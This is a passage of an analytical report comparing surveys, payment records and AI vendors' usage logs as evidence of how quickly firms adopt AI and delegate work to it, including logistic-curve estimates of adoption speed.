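The two sources differ less on the pace of adoption than on its level. If adoption in both follows the logistic curve described earlier and every firm eventually adopts, Ramp's rise from 43.8 to 55.9 percent in a year gives a rate r of about 0.49, and so does the BTOS's rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent in 11 months. On these assumptions, Ramp's customers are a little under three years ahead of American firms in general. But the match in pace depends on assuming that every firm will adopt. If adoption instead levelled off at 70 percent, r would be 0.86 for Ramp and 0.55 for the BTOS.

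### Use without payment

Payment data miss free chatbots, employees' personal accounts, systems that a firm builds itself and AI features inside other software. In the clearest case, only 4.3 percent of Ramp's customers paid Google for AI in December 2025, but Ramp acknowledges that many more probably use the Gemini chatbot, which comes with Google's office software at no separate charge.

The amount of unpaid use could be large. In a July 2026 survey by Chase (2026), 83 percent of business owners said they used AI, counting features inside other software, and 44 percent said they used it daily. At the end of 2025, only 17.7 percent of the small businesses in the bank's payment data had ever paid for it. Unpaid use is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since the BTOS, which also counts free tools, finds that fewer than one in four small firms use AI. Owners who answer a bank's survey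 may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, and they could count as users just because their ordinary software includes AI features.

In other respects, payment data are better than surveys. They don't depend on anyone's memory or interpretation of a question, and they identify the firm, so researchers can link them to other data. For example, Ramp and Revelio Labs joined payments to workforce records for more than 21,000 firms (Kharazian, 2026, *Does AI eliminate jobs?*).

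Ramp also has a commercial interest in AI adoption because it sells a product for managing what companies spend on AI. When it began to publish spending per employee, it wrote that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", although little more than half of its customers were paying for any. In its spring report, Ramp says that the top quarter of AI spenders more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while firms that spent nothing on AI grew by 15 percent. But fast-growing companies have more staff and more money to spend on everything, including AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of what AI did for them. Ramp does publish results that AI companies would not welcome, including a series on weak spending, and its adoption counts are more trustworthy than its claims about returns.

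### A few very heavy spenders

Most firms that pay for AI spend little on it. Kharazian reports that the median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee in October, less than the roughly $20 cost of a basic chatbot subscription. Among the top 1 percent of firms, the median was about $10,200 per employee, more than 600 times as much. These firms, mostly venture-funded companies in technology, finance and technical services, supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses in Ramp's data.

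In October, engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent by October, possibly because firms were setting up chatbots to answer customers. If so, the increase is a sign of growing delegation, since such chatbots often reply without anyone approving the message.

Monthly changes among the heaviest spenders are unreliable because the group is small and some transactions arrive late. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that the top 1 percent cut their spending by 9.7 percent in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. A month later Ramp put the August figure at $8,568, which would mean that spending rose that month unless July's figure was also revised upward.

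Ramp has also looked for signs of AI working without people. If agents ran around the clock, Sunday would account for about a seventh of the week's tokens, or 14 percent. Kharazian and Stevens (2026) found in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that Sunday's share of tokens fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. They conclude that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

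The timing is decent evidence about who starts the work, but weaker evidence about whether anyone supervises it. Calder's ordering agent would also be busiest on weekdays, when plumbers buy parts, even though nobody approves most of its orders. An engineer can also start an agent on Tuesday morning and look only at the finished program. The token data cover only customers that use Ramp's spend-tracking product, so the Sunday share could have fallen because more conventional companies signed up for it.

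### Firms that stop paying

Cancellations are the most direct evidence in these sources that organizations can reverse adoption. In 2022, barely half of the Ramp customers that subscribed to an AI product were still subscribers at the end of the year. By 2024 the share was more than 80 percent.

Cancellation rates for single suppliers look worse. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, about 4 percent of businesses cancelled with OpenAI each month, and about the same share cancelled with Anthropic. At that pace, only 61 percent of customers would remain after a year (0.96 to the power of 12). Firms find it easy to leave a supplier, but many that do still pay another one for AI. In January 2026, 79 percent of Anthropic's customers on Ramp also paid OpenAI, and Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had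 switched from another supplier.

A firm that stops paying for AI may keep using it. The Information, a technology news site, suggests that companies could cancel paid chatbots because free versions of Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot come with office software. Ramp would record these companies as having given up AI.

Retention looks worse in sellers' billing records. ChartMogul's *The AI churn wave* found that the median company built around AI kept only 40 percent of its existing customers' revenue, not counting upgrades, though that was up from 27 percent at the start of the year. Its sample includes makers of cheap products, which customers drop most readily. Larger contracts probably last longer. The average AI contract in Ramp's data grew from about $39,000 in 2023 to $530,000 in 2025, and many of the largest were for customer service agents and other systems that a firm cannot replace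 quickly.

### How small businesses start

The JPMorganChase study follows 4.6 million small businesses from 2019 to 2025 and looks for payments to the makers of more than 500 AI tools. It counts a business as an adopter from its first payment onwards, even if it never pays again. The share of adopters rose from 5.2 percent in January 2023 to 17.7 percent in December 2025.

JPMorganChase notes that the last figure is close to the BTOS rate for the same period. The match is mostly luck, because the bank's figure includes firms that stopped paying years ago and people who work for themselves, while the BTOS asks employers about the past two weeks and includes free tools. Among employers in the bank's data, 26.1 percent had paid for AI at some point, compared with 15.3 percent of businesses without staff. Having employees mattered more than revenue, as employers with revenue of $250,000 or less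 were more likely to have paid than businesses without staff that earned more than that.

The study's main finding is that newer businesses adopt AI much faster. It took 77 months for 10 percent of the businesses that started in 2019 to pay for AI, but only six months for those that started in 2025. The last column below adds the approximate date when each group reached 10 percent, counting from the middle of its starting year.

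| Year the business started | Paid for AI in its first month | Months until 10% had paid | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.2% | 77 | December 2025 |
| 2020 | 1.7% | 62 | September 2025 |
| 2021 | 1.7% | 51 | October 2025 |
| 2022 | 1.5% | 37 | August 2025 |
| 2023 | 1.6% | 23 | June 2025 |
| 2024 | 4.1% | 15 | October 2025 |
| 2025 | 6.5% | 6 | End of 2025 |

Every group reached 10 percent at about the same time. The thirteenfold speed-up therefore mainly reflects when cheap, useful AI came on the market, and a business that opened in 2019 could hardly have bought it sooner. New businesses still seem somewhat quicker to adopt AI, since in six months they caught up with businesses that had been open for six years.

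Spending per business has fallen while the number of buyers has grown. The median user paid about $80 a month in 2022 and $30 in 2025, because most newcomers chose basic subscriptions. Businesses that had already adopted spent more over time. Those that first paid in 2019 went from about $50 a month to $70 in two years and about $90 by 2025. Those that first paid in 2024 went from $21 to $28 in two years. JPMorganChase describes the newer group's spending as flatter. That is true in dollars, but the two-year percentage increases were similar, at about 33 percent for the 2024 group and 40 percent for the 2019 group. Part of the growth in both groups could come from light spenders cancelling, if the medians cover only businesses that still pay.

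The study classifies a business as a "consistent" user if it paid for AI in at least half of the months observed that year, or if its spending was in the top tenth. About 55 percent of users were consistent in 2023, when many were trying generative AI for the first time, and about 63 percent were in 2025. The share of generative AI customers that made at least 12 payments in a year rose faster, from 12 to 31 percent. This measure is strict, because a business that starts a single monthly subscription in February cannot make 12 payments by December.

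JPMorganChase interprets these figures as a move from experiments to routine use. The figures fit that interpretation, but each year's figure describes a different set of businesses. The share of regular buyers would also rise if occasional buyers stopped buying and new buyers subscribed from the start. The bank could check by counting how many of the occasional buyers of 2023 were paying regularly two years later.

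## Usage logs of AI companies

A firm can pay for a chatbot every month and hardly use it. The company that sells the chatbot can tell, because every message passes through its computers. OpenAI and Anthropic have published studies of their usage logs, which record when people used AI, how much text it produced and what they asked it to do. These logs are the most direct evidence on depth and among the few sources of evidence on delegation.

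### How fast use grows inside firms

Chatterji and colleagues studied organizations that opened a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace between January 2024 and March 2026. For each week, they counted messages, active users and output tokens. They then linked parts of these records to other data, which gave them four samples.

| Sample | Size | Used to study |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workspaces | Customers that adopted from January 2024 to March 2026 | Growth in use |
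| Firms with job titles | 1,764 organizations, 17.4 million messages | Which workers use it |
| Firms with classified messages | 973 organizations, 8.7 million messages | What they use it for |
| US public companies | 417 adopters, 11,784 others | Which firms adopt |

Between June 2025 and March 2026, output tokens rose about sevenfold. Half of the increase came from new customers and half from firms that had adopted by June 2025. Those earlier adopters produced all of the tokens in June 2025 and about four-sevenths in March 2026, so their own output rose about fourfold. A survey that asked only whether firms use AI would have missed that rise, because these firms were already users.

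AI use accelerated in early 2026 both at firms that had adopted it at least a year earlier and at firms that had only just adopted it. This timing better fits a change that reached all customers at the same time, such as a better model or a new feature. If growth had come mainly from each firm slowly learning what to do with AI, older and newer customers would have sped up at different times. Depth of use may therefore rise faster than the history of seed corn would suggest, because a supplier can improve the product for every customer at once.

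However, token counts can grow without any change in how people work, because they measure how much text the model writes. Suppose Calder's staff send 600 messages a week in both months, but a new model replies with 800 tokens instead of 200. Calder's token count quadruples although nobody there uses AI for anything new. Chatterji and colleagues also count messages and active users, but they report growth only in tokens, so longer answers could explain part of the rise. Judging by workers' reports, the average user's hours with AI at work have been flat since late 2024, which is a reason to suspect that longer answers did contribute.

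The fourfold figure is also a total, and a few firms may dominate it, as a few do in Ramp's spending data. If 95 of 100 equal-sized customers used the same number of tokens as before and the other five each used 61 times as many, the total would still quadruple. A median for the same firms would show whether the typical customer had increased its use.

### Which firms and workers use it most

Companies that adopt ChatGPT Enterprise tend to be large. In 2024, the median public company that adopted it had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, compared with $210 million and 424 employees for the median non-adopter. Some non-adopters may use Claude or another product, so the comparison describes OpenAI's customers better than AI users in general. Companies that had spent more per employee on sales and administration in earlier years were also more likely to adopt. Chatterji and colleagues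 suggest that such companies have the organizational skills to put AI to use, but the link is half as strong, and not statistically significant, when they leave out technology and other research-heavy sectors.

Among firms that have adopted AI, the pattern by size reverses. Larger firms had fewer weekly users per employee, though each user sent about as many messages. Employment-weighted survey rates therefore overstate individual use most at larger firms, which carry the most weight in those rates.

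Six months after adoption, managers and directors made up about 24 percent of the average firm's weekly users, and early-career staff and trainees made up about 7 percent. But the junior users sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm, while managers and executives sent fewer than average. Analysts and marketing staff were also heavy users.

These figures do not show what share of managers or juniors use ChatGPT, because OpenAI's records do not include the number of employees a firm has in each role. If 6 of Calder's 120 weekly users worked in accounts, they could be everyone in a six-person office or a fifth of a 30-person one, and the logs would be identical. In addition, about 30 percent of users at the average firm were contractors or had job titles too vague or incomplete to classify.

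Without these totals, the logs are of limited use in the debate about young workers. Heavy use by juniors could mean that AI is taking over their tasks or making them more useful. If the number of junior users falls, juniors may have lost interest, or the firm may have hired fewer of them.

Workers mostly use AI for ordinary office work. In a given week, more than half of active users asked for help with documentation or technical writing, and nearly half asked for technical help with software and devices. Many users asked for help with legal questions, market research and financial tasks, but these made up a small share of messages. Finance workers asked more about finance and engineers more about faulty code, yet writing, communication and technical help were common in every role and major industry. This breadth suggests that staff find their own uses for a general tool, as Calder's did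 at its third stage, and a person usually reads the result.

### How Anthropic labels automation

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, comes closer to measuring delegation. It mainly covers traffic from Claude.ai, the chat service, and from the application programming interface (API), through which a company's own software sends requests to Claude. The index uses the API traffic to study business use.

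In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) use a language model to assign each sampled conversation to one of five types of interaction, and they group these types under two labels.

| Type | What the user does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task, with little further exchange | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then sends back corrections | Automation |
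| Task iteration | Works on the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks Claude to explain something | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on existing work | Augmentation |

The automation share probably overstates how much work people delegate, because it includes conversations in which a person approves the result. If a Calder clerk asks Claude to translate a letter, reads the translation and mails it, the conversation counts as automation. An agent that sends the letter without showing it to anyone would get the same label.

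| Data from | Chat: augmentation | Chat: automation | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | Not yet measured |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| February 2026 | 53% | | Fell sharply |

In chat, automation overtook augmentation in the summer of 2025 and then fell back. Appel and colleagues suggest that new features, such as memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more closely. Programmers were also moving their work from chat to the API, which would have reduced automation in chat even if each programmer was delegating more. The chat data are therefore a poor guide to whether people overall are delegating more work.

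The API series began in September 2025 with the widely quoted finding that 77 percent of business use followed an automation pattern. In the January 2026 edition, the share was still about 75 percent. Most American employers in the BTOS reported only augmentation. This is consistent with the API figures because the survey fully counts firms whose staff use only a chatbot, while the API data excludes them. A single firm that sends Claude a million invoices could also sway the API figure.

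### The fall of March 2026

Anthropic (2026) reported in March that automation in API traffic had "decreased sharply" in its latest sample, which covered one week in February. The report's main text doesn't give the size of the decrease or its cause. If businesses had taken tasks back from AI, that would be important evidence that delegation is reversible.

The more likely explanation is a change in what the index counts. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic. It splits work into many small API calls, and the index labels each call as a separate task. If a programmer tells Claude Code to fix a fault in Calder's ordering software and then goes to lunch, the session as a whole is a directive, which counts as automation. But if the session is split into 40 calls, many of the records would contain half-finished code, a test result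 and a further change. A classifier could easily mislabel these as a person and Claude refining the code together.

A 2025 Anthropic study, quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index*, found that 79 percent of Claude Code conversations were automation. Adding traffic that is 79 percent automated to traffic that is 75 percent automated raises the average, so growth in Claude Code could not have caused the fall if the index had counted whole sessions. Either splitting the sessions changed the labels, or programmers had begun to supervise Claude Code much more closely than they did in 2025.

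There is little sign that people are supervising AI more closely. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that between October 2025 and April 2026 people increasingly had Claude Code carry out work from end to end, including running the finished software. In the March edition, API requests were still far more likely than chats to be directive. Two largely automated uses, sales outreach and financial trading, at least doubled their share of API traffic in three months. The trade publication PPC Land also attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

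Businesses probably did not take work back from AI on a large scale. Anthropic could settle this by labelling one week of Claude Code traffic twice, first as separate calls and then as whole sessions. If the automation share is much higher for whole sessions, the fall in that share came from how the traffic was counted.

By the next edition, in June, Anthropic had replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling, and the edition's main text gives no automation share for the API. Anthropic last updated the index's dashboard on June 26, and no later edition had appeared there by mid-November. The series that seemed best suited to tracking delegation by businesses therefore has two comparable points, 77 and about 75 percent, which are too few and too close together to show a trend.

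### The same task in chat and with an agent

The June edition compares how much Claude decided for itself in different products. A model rated this for each conversation on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About a third of the difference arose because people used Claude Code to make different things, and the rest because they handed over more of the decisions when making the same things.

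The median conversation that produced a blog post in chat or Cowork had 13 rounds of exchange, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Claude Code users choose Anthropic's strongest models more often, but even among sessions that ran on the mid-range model Sonnet, Claude Code scored 0.26 points higher. How much people delegate seems to depend on the product as well as the model, so a firm that moves its staff from a chatbot to an agent may delegate more even if the model stays the same. However, people who like to delegate may also choose Claude Code, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

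### The shift from chat to agents

Johnston and colleagues found in OpenAI's data that 17.3 percent of people with an organizational account used the Codex agent in the four weeks to June 11, 2026. But Codex produced 63.3 percent of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens on those accounts. At OpenAI itself, Codex's share of output tokens was 99.8 percent.

A small group of heavy users accounts for most of the difference between those two figures. Codex produced 26.8 percent of the tokens for the average engineer at an outside organization, but 88.3 percent for all such engineers combined. The corresponding figures for legal staff are 1.9 and 17.6 percent. If nine of ten engineers each generated 1,000 tokens in chat and the tenth generated 90,000 with Codex, the average engineer's Codex share would be 10 percent, but the group's would be 91 percent. The average is therefore a better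 measure of how many people have changed the way they work, because a few heavy users can dominate the total.

Weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers. Part of this growth came after OpenAI launched desktop apps for Codex and opened it to free accounts. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic analysed 1.2 million sessions of its Cowork agent from more than 600,000 organizations in May 2026, and about half of the use was for business operations and text-based work.

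OpenAI's two studies are hard to reconcile on when agents began producing most of the tokens organizations use. Chatterji and colleagues report that ChatGPT and similar tools still produced the overwhelming majority of Enterprise tokens up to March 2026, but Johnston and colleagues report that Codex produced 63 percent of organizational tokens by June. Even if Codex had produced a fifth of the tokens in March, its output would have had to grow about sevenfold in under three months, assuming ChatGPT's output stayed the same. However, Johnston and colleagues include the Business plan as well as Enterprise. Business customers may have switched earlier, in which case the change at any one firm was less abrupt than the two figures suggest.

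People who use an agent also don't always delegate work to it. About 40 percent of Codex turns, meaning a request and the work that follows it, involved no outside tool, so some people were just chatting with it, while 22 percent of ChatGPT turns used one. Among organizational users of Codex, 67.4 percent never had two agents running at once during the week studied. About 30 percent used "skills", which are saved instructions for repeating a piece of work. Skill use is a better sign than token use that a firm has built an agent into its routine.

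People are giving Codex longer tasks. The share of users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. This figure covers only personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, and a model estimated the hours. The share also rises when people make more requests, even if the tasks don't get longer. The share of all requests that are this long would better measure how ambitious requests have become.

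### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most detailed data on how long agents run without a person stepping in. Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months.

The longest turns did get longer. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42 minutes. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers tend to give an agent less freedom, so the typical turn could stay short even if every existing user was delegating more. Tracking users who joined in the same month would separate the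 effect of newcomers from changes in how existing users delegate.

Anthropic compares these times with a test by the evaluation organization METR, in which Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. The comparison is loose because METR measures how long a human would need, and an agent may do five hours of human work in minutes. The rise in the longest turns is better evidence for the same conclusion. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, so habits and trust were probably part of the cause. Models have improved a great deal since these data were collected, and the longest turns are probably longer now.

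Turn length is still an indirect measure of delegation, because a user may watch the screen the whole time. Approval settings measure it more directly. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with around 750.

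Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic interprets the two changes as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks and more goes wrong. The figures compare people at different levels of experience, so some of the apparent growth in trust could be due to users who disliked working with an agent quitting before their 750th session.

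Anthropic found that, in chat, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it and less likely to hand the task over. This contradicted the company's earlier guess. People may be learning to use chat for thinking problems through and agents for well-defined work.

Another way to measure delegation is by who makes the decisions. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each and attribute them to the person or to Claude. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about 12 for users the model rated as experts in the subject and about five for novices, so knowing a subject well seems to help people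 delegate more.

These studies of Claude Code cover only sessions in which a person takes part. Companies also run it as an automated step in other software, without a person involved. The decision study excludes this use, which makes up a substantial share of activity. The published figures therefore omit the use that involves the most delegation.

Anthropic's data on API use partly fill the gap. In February 2026 the company reported on nearly a million tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or sending an email.

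| Among sampled tool calls | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions | 80% |
| A person apparently involved in some way | 73% |
| The same, for the simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, for the most complex tasks | 67% |
| Apparently irreversible | 0.8% |

About a quarter of the actions had no visible human involvement, and that share was higher for complex work, where mistakes may be harder to spot. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8 percent, could not be undone.

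A model inferred human involvement from the text around each call, so it may have missed people who review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic cannot observe, or counted people who are nominally in charge but don't read the output. Even at Anthropic, non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). The sample also counts actions, so one programming agent that edits 500 files carries as much weight as 500 firms whose agents each send one email. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering.

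### How far to trust the logs

Each log covers a single supplier, while many firms use several. If a firm moved half its work from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's data would show a decline and Anthropic's would show growth, even though the firm used AI as much as before. Claude's users also do an unusual amount of coding. Programming and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of Claude chats in February 2026, whereas only 13 percent of the American firms whose workers used generative AI reported using it for coding. Anthropic's figures are therefore a better guide to software work than to typical office work.

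Both companies use language models to classify the conversations, partly to protect customers' privacy, and have done some checks on the results. In Anthropic's study of programming, more than 90 percent of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or changing code did contain code changes. That is reassuring about the labels for what people were doing, but detecting that code changed is much easier than telling who made a decision.

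Constant classification errors tend to make changes look smaller than they are. Suppose 75 percent of conversations are really automation, and the classifier is right nine times out of ten for both labels. The measured share is then 70 percent (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and if the true share rises by 10 points, the measured share rises by only 8. A new classifier or unit of counting can also move the measured share when usage hasn't changed, and Anthropic has changed its methods repeatedly. Differences within one edition are therefore more reliable than differences between editions.

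The logs also end when the model delivers its answer, so researchers cannot tell whether anyone used the code, sent the letter or acted on the advice. Anthropic judges success by evidence inside the session, such as passing tests or a user's thanks. Even among users with at least intermediate knowledge, only 28 to 33 percent of sessions met its strictest standard, though more than 90 percent were at least partly successful. A long session with many tokens may therefore be valuable work or a series of failed attempts.

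The logs also show little about how firms reorganize their work. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often required reorganizing jobs around AI. Such reorganization also makes a firm's use of AI harder to reverse. The companies were all Anthropic customers, so their experience may be better than that of firms that tried Claude and stopped using it.

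Finally, these studies come from the companies that sell the products. Chatterji and colleagues, like Johnston and colleagues, are either OpenAI employees or academics whom OpenAI paid as contractors. OpenAI benefits if customers believe that agents are taking over office work, and Anthropic benefits if regulators believe that people usually supervise its agents. These interests are more likely to affect which results the companies release than to make the counts wrong. Both companies publish unflattering results, such as the small share of personal users who have tried Codex, but OpenAI used only a random sample of its public-company customers, to avoid disclosing sensitive facts about its business, and Anthropic stopped giving the API automation share in its main reports after that share fell.

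Outsiders can check some of this. Anthropic publishes data alongside its index, and in 2026 it let three outside research groups design their own studies using aggregate records of Claude use. Such access would be most valuable for records that the published studies leave out, especially those of agents running without a person in the session.

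## How the sources compare and what speed they show

No single source can show how fast AI is spreading. Usage logs are detailed but cover only one supplier's customers, while a national survey covers every kind of firm in little detail. The table shows what each kind of source counts, which way it probably errs, and what it can measure.

| Kind of source | What it counts | Likely error | Breadth | Depth | Delegation |
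|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official surveys | Firms that report using AI in the past two weeks | Too low, because respondents may not know what staff use | Yes | A little | No |
| Surveys of executives and workers | Firms whose executives report AI; workers who use it | Executives: too high for firms in general. Workers: uncertain | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Administrative records | Jobs, hours and pay | May credit AI with effects that have other causes | Only if linked to a survey | Only if linked to a survey | No |
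| Job postings and company documents | Firms that seek AI skills or describe their AI | Postings: too low. Annual reports: probably too high | Roughly | Roughly | No |
| Payment records | Firms that pay an AI supplier | Too low where use is free; too high if the sample favours keen buyers | Yes | Yes, as spending | No |
| Usage logs | Messages, tokens and actions of one supplier's customers | Too high for the typical firm, because heavy users dominate totals | No | Yes | Partly |

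### Which source to trust

The BTOS is the best source for the share of American firms that use AI, because its sample closely resembles the population of firms. Allen agrees, and recommends the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. Allen treats the 78 percent figure from the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI tools at work, which is a better use of the figure than quoting it as an adoption rate.

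Measuring depth of use requires both worker surveys, which are better for the typical user, and logs, which are better for the total volume of use. Payment records are the best evidence on whether firms keep AI after buying it. Job postings are most useful for the years before ChatGPT. The strongest design for studying how AI affects jobs links administrative records to a survey of who uses AI, as the Danish studies do.

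Logs of what people use AI for differ from workers' survey answers and from one another. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with task data from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, and the correlation between any two of the four was below 0.4. The likely cause is how software classifies the chats. The government's list of tasks combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job, but a classifier usually has only the text of a chat and not the user's occupation, so it puts many chats under a few general headings. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations whose task list includes it. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a report.

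Logs are therefore a fair guide to the activities people use AI for, such as writing, but a poor one to which occupations' work it is doing. This weakens part of the American payroll study, which used Claude logs to conclude that young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks over to Claude.

### Where independent sources agree

Agreement between sources is stronger evidence when they are prone to different errors. For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) put their questions to a second online panel, run by another company, in late 2024. In that panel, 27.1 percent of workers used generative AI, compared with 26.5 percent in their own survey. The match makes a fault in one company's panel unlikely. But both panels consist of people who volunteer for online surveys, so the match is little evidence on whether such people are keener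 on AI than others.

The sources agree most closely on daily use, which they put at between a quarter and a third of people who use AI at work. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 29 percent of those who used generative AI at work in November 2025 did so daily (12 / 40.7). Allen cites another national survey that found 33 percent in December 2025, and Gallup's figures for February 2026 imply 26 percent.

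Evidence from firms fits this. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment and Productivity* covers businesses in seven states in and around the Mississippi valley. In May 2026, 34 percent of them reported that a small share of their employees used AI regularly, and another 25 percent were still testing it. Ramp's records also show that the median firm paying for AI spends little on it.

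### How fast firms are adopting AI

The logistic curve from the start of the report can turn two readings into a speed. Solved for the rate, the formula is:

r = [ln(p2 / (K − p2)) − ln(p1 / (K − p1))] / (t2 − t1)

The BTOS rate rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, 0.88 years later. If every firm eventually adopts AI (K = 100 percent), r is (−1.12 + 1.56) / 0.88, or about 0.5 per year. At that rate, half of American firms would be using AI about 2.2 years after the October reading, at the end of 2028. If K is lower, reaching half would take longer.

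| Assumed ceiling | r per year | October 2027 | October 2028 | Half of all firms use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 35% | 47% | After 2.2 years |
| 60% | 0.61 | 34% | 42% | After 3.2 years |
| 40% | 0.84 | 31% | 36% | Never |

All three curves pass exactly through both readings because, once the ceiling is chosen, the rate and midpoint can always be adjusted to fit two points. The fit is therefore no evidence that adoption follows an S-curve. A straight line also passes through both points, and it reaches half of firms in about 3.1 years. Even in October 2027, the curves with ceilings of 100 and 60 percent will differ by less than 1.5 percentage points, so it could take two more years of surveys to tell them apart.

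Kent Applied lists 24 readings from before the Bureau renamed AI in its question. A logistic curve fitted to all of them, again with a ceiling of 100 percent, also gives an r of 0.50, so the earlier estimate did not depend on two unusual endpoints. But r rose from about 0.39 in the first 12 surveys to about 0.65 in the last 12. Adoption was growing by roughly 6 percentage points a year in the first period and 11 in the second. The Bureau replaces its sample every year, so new firms could account for some of the change in pace. If the faster rate continued, half of firms would use AI by the middle of 2028. At the slower rate, they would reach half in the summer of 2029. Growth shows no sign yet of slowing, as it would have by now if adoption were near a ceiling.

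Bick and colleagues' worker surveys provide an independent check. Their eight quarterly readings give an r of about 0.35 with the same ceiling, compared with 0.49 for Ramp's customers. The three sources put adoption at very different levels but imply fairly similar speeds. The choice of endpoints can be misleading, as the worker series shows. Its r is 0.29 when measured from August 2024 to May 2026, but 0.40 when measured from the dip three months later.

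### Why tokens grow faster than the number of users

The volume of AI use has grown much faster than the share of firms using it. Output tokens on ChatGPT Enterprise rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. The growth factor gives the doubling time:

doubling time = months × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

A sevenfold rise in nine months means doubling about every 3.2 months (9 × ln 2 / ln 7). At firms that had already adopted by June 2025, tokens rose about fourfold, doubling every 4.5 months. The share of firms in the BTOS that use AI would take about 21 months to double at its average growth rate over the past year.

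These speeds can all be right, because the number of firms is only one of several things that determine the number of tokens:

total tokens = firms × users per firm × messages per user × tokens per message

The BTOS tracks only the number of firms using AI, which cannot exceed the number of firms in the country. The other three terms have no such limit. Suppose a fixed group of firms gets 1.5 times as many users, each user sends a third more messages, and replies become twice as long. Tokens then quadruple (1.5 × 1.33 × 2) while the share of firms using AI stays the same. If the number of firms using AI also grows by three quarters, and the new firms use it as much as the others, tokens rise sevenfold.

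The comparison is limited because the tokens come from one product. OpenAI may have won some business from competitors, which would add to its token count without adding to AI use as a whole. Companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise are also larger and probably keener on AI than the typical firm in the BTOS. And nine months is a short period to extrapolate from. If use kept doubling every 4.5 months, ten more doublings would multiply existing customers' use about a thousandfold in under four years.

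Neither speed measures how much work organizations delegate to AI. When Calder Fittings let its agent order without approval, its answer to the BTOS stayed "yes", and its token count could have risen or fallen. Chatterji and colleagues found that the growth in Enterprise tokens came mainly from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than the Codex agent, so most of it probably reflects more or longer chats. Heavier use also does not reliably lead people to delegate more. In late 2025, Anthropic recorded a broad shift in its chat product back towards working with Claude rather than delegating to it.

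### Earlier technologies at the same age

In September 2025 Anthropic wrote that AI was spreading on shorter timelines than the technologies of the 20th century. Whether that is true depends on the starting date chosen for each technology. Bick, Blandin and Deming start from the first mass-market product. For computers they use the release of the IBM PC in August 1981, for the internet its opening to commercial traffic in April 1995, and for AI the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. To make the answers comparable, they modelled their survey question about AI on one that the US government had asked about computers since 1984.

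In October 1984, when the IBM PC was three years and two months old, 25 percent of American workers used a computer for their jobs. Generative AI reached the same age in early 2026, and in that February's survey 43.4 percent of workers used it. The 2024 working paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* described AI adoption at work as equally fast as the PC's, with AI at 27 percent after two years. The 2026 journal version, which has the same title, describes AI adoption as faster. Between the two versions, the economists raised their 2024 estimate from 26.5 percent to an average of about 32 percent for the same two survey rounds.

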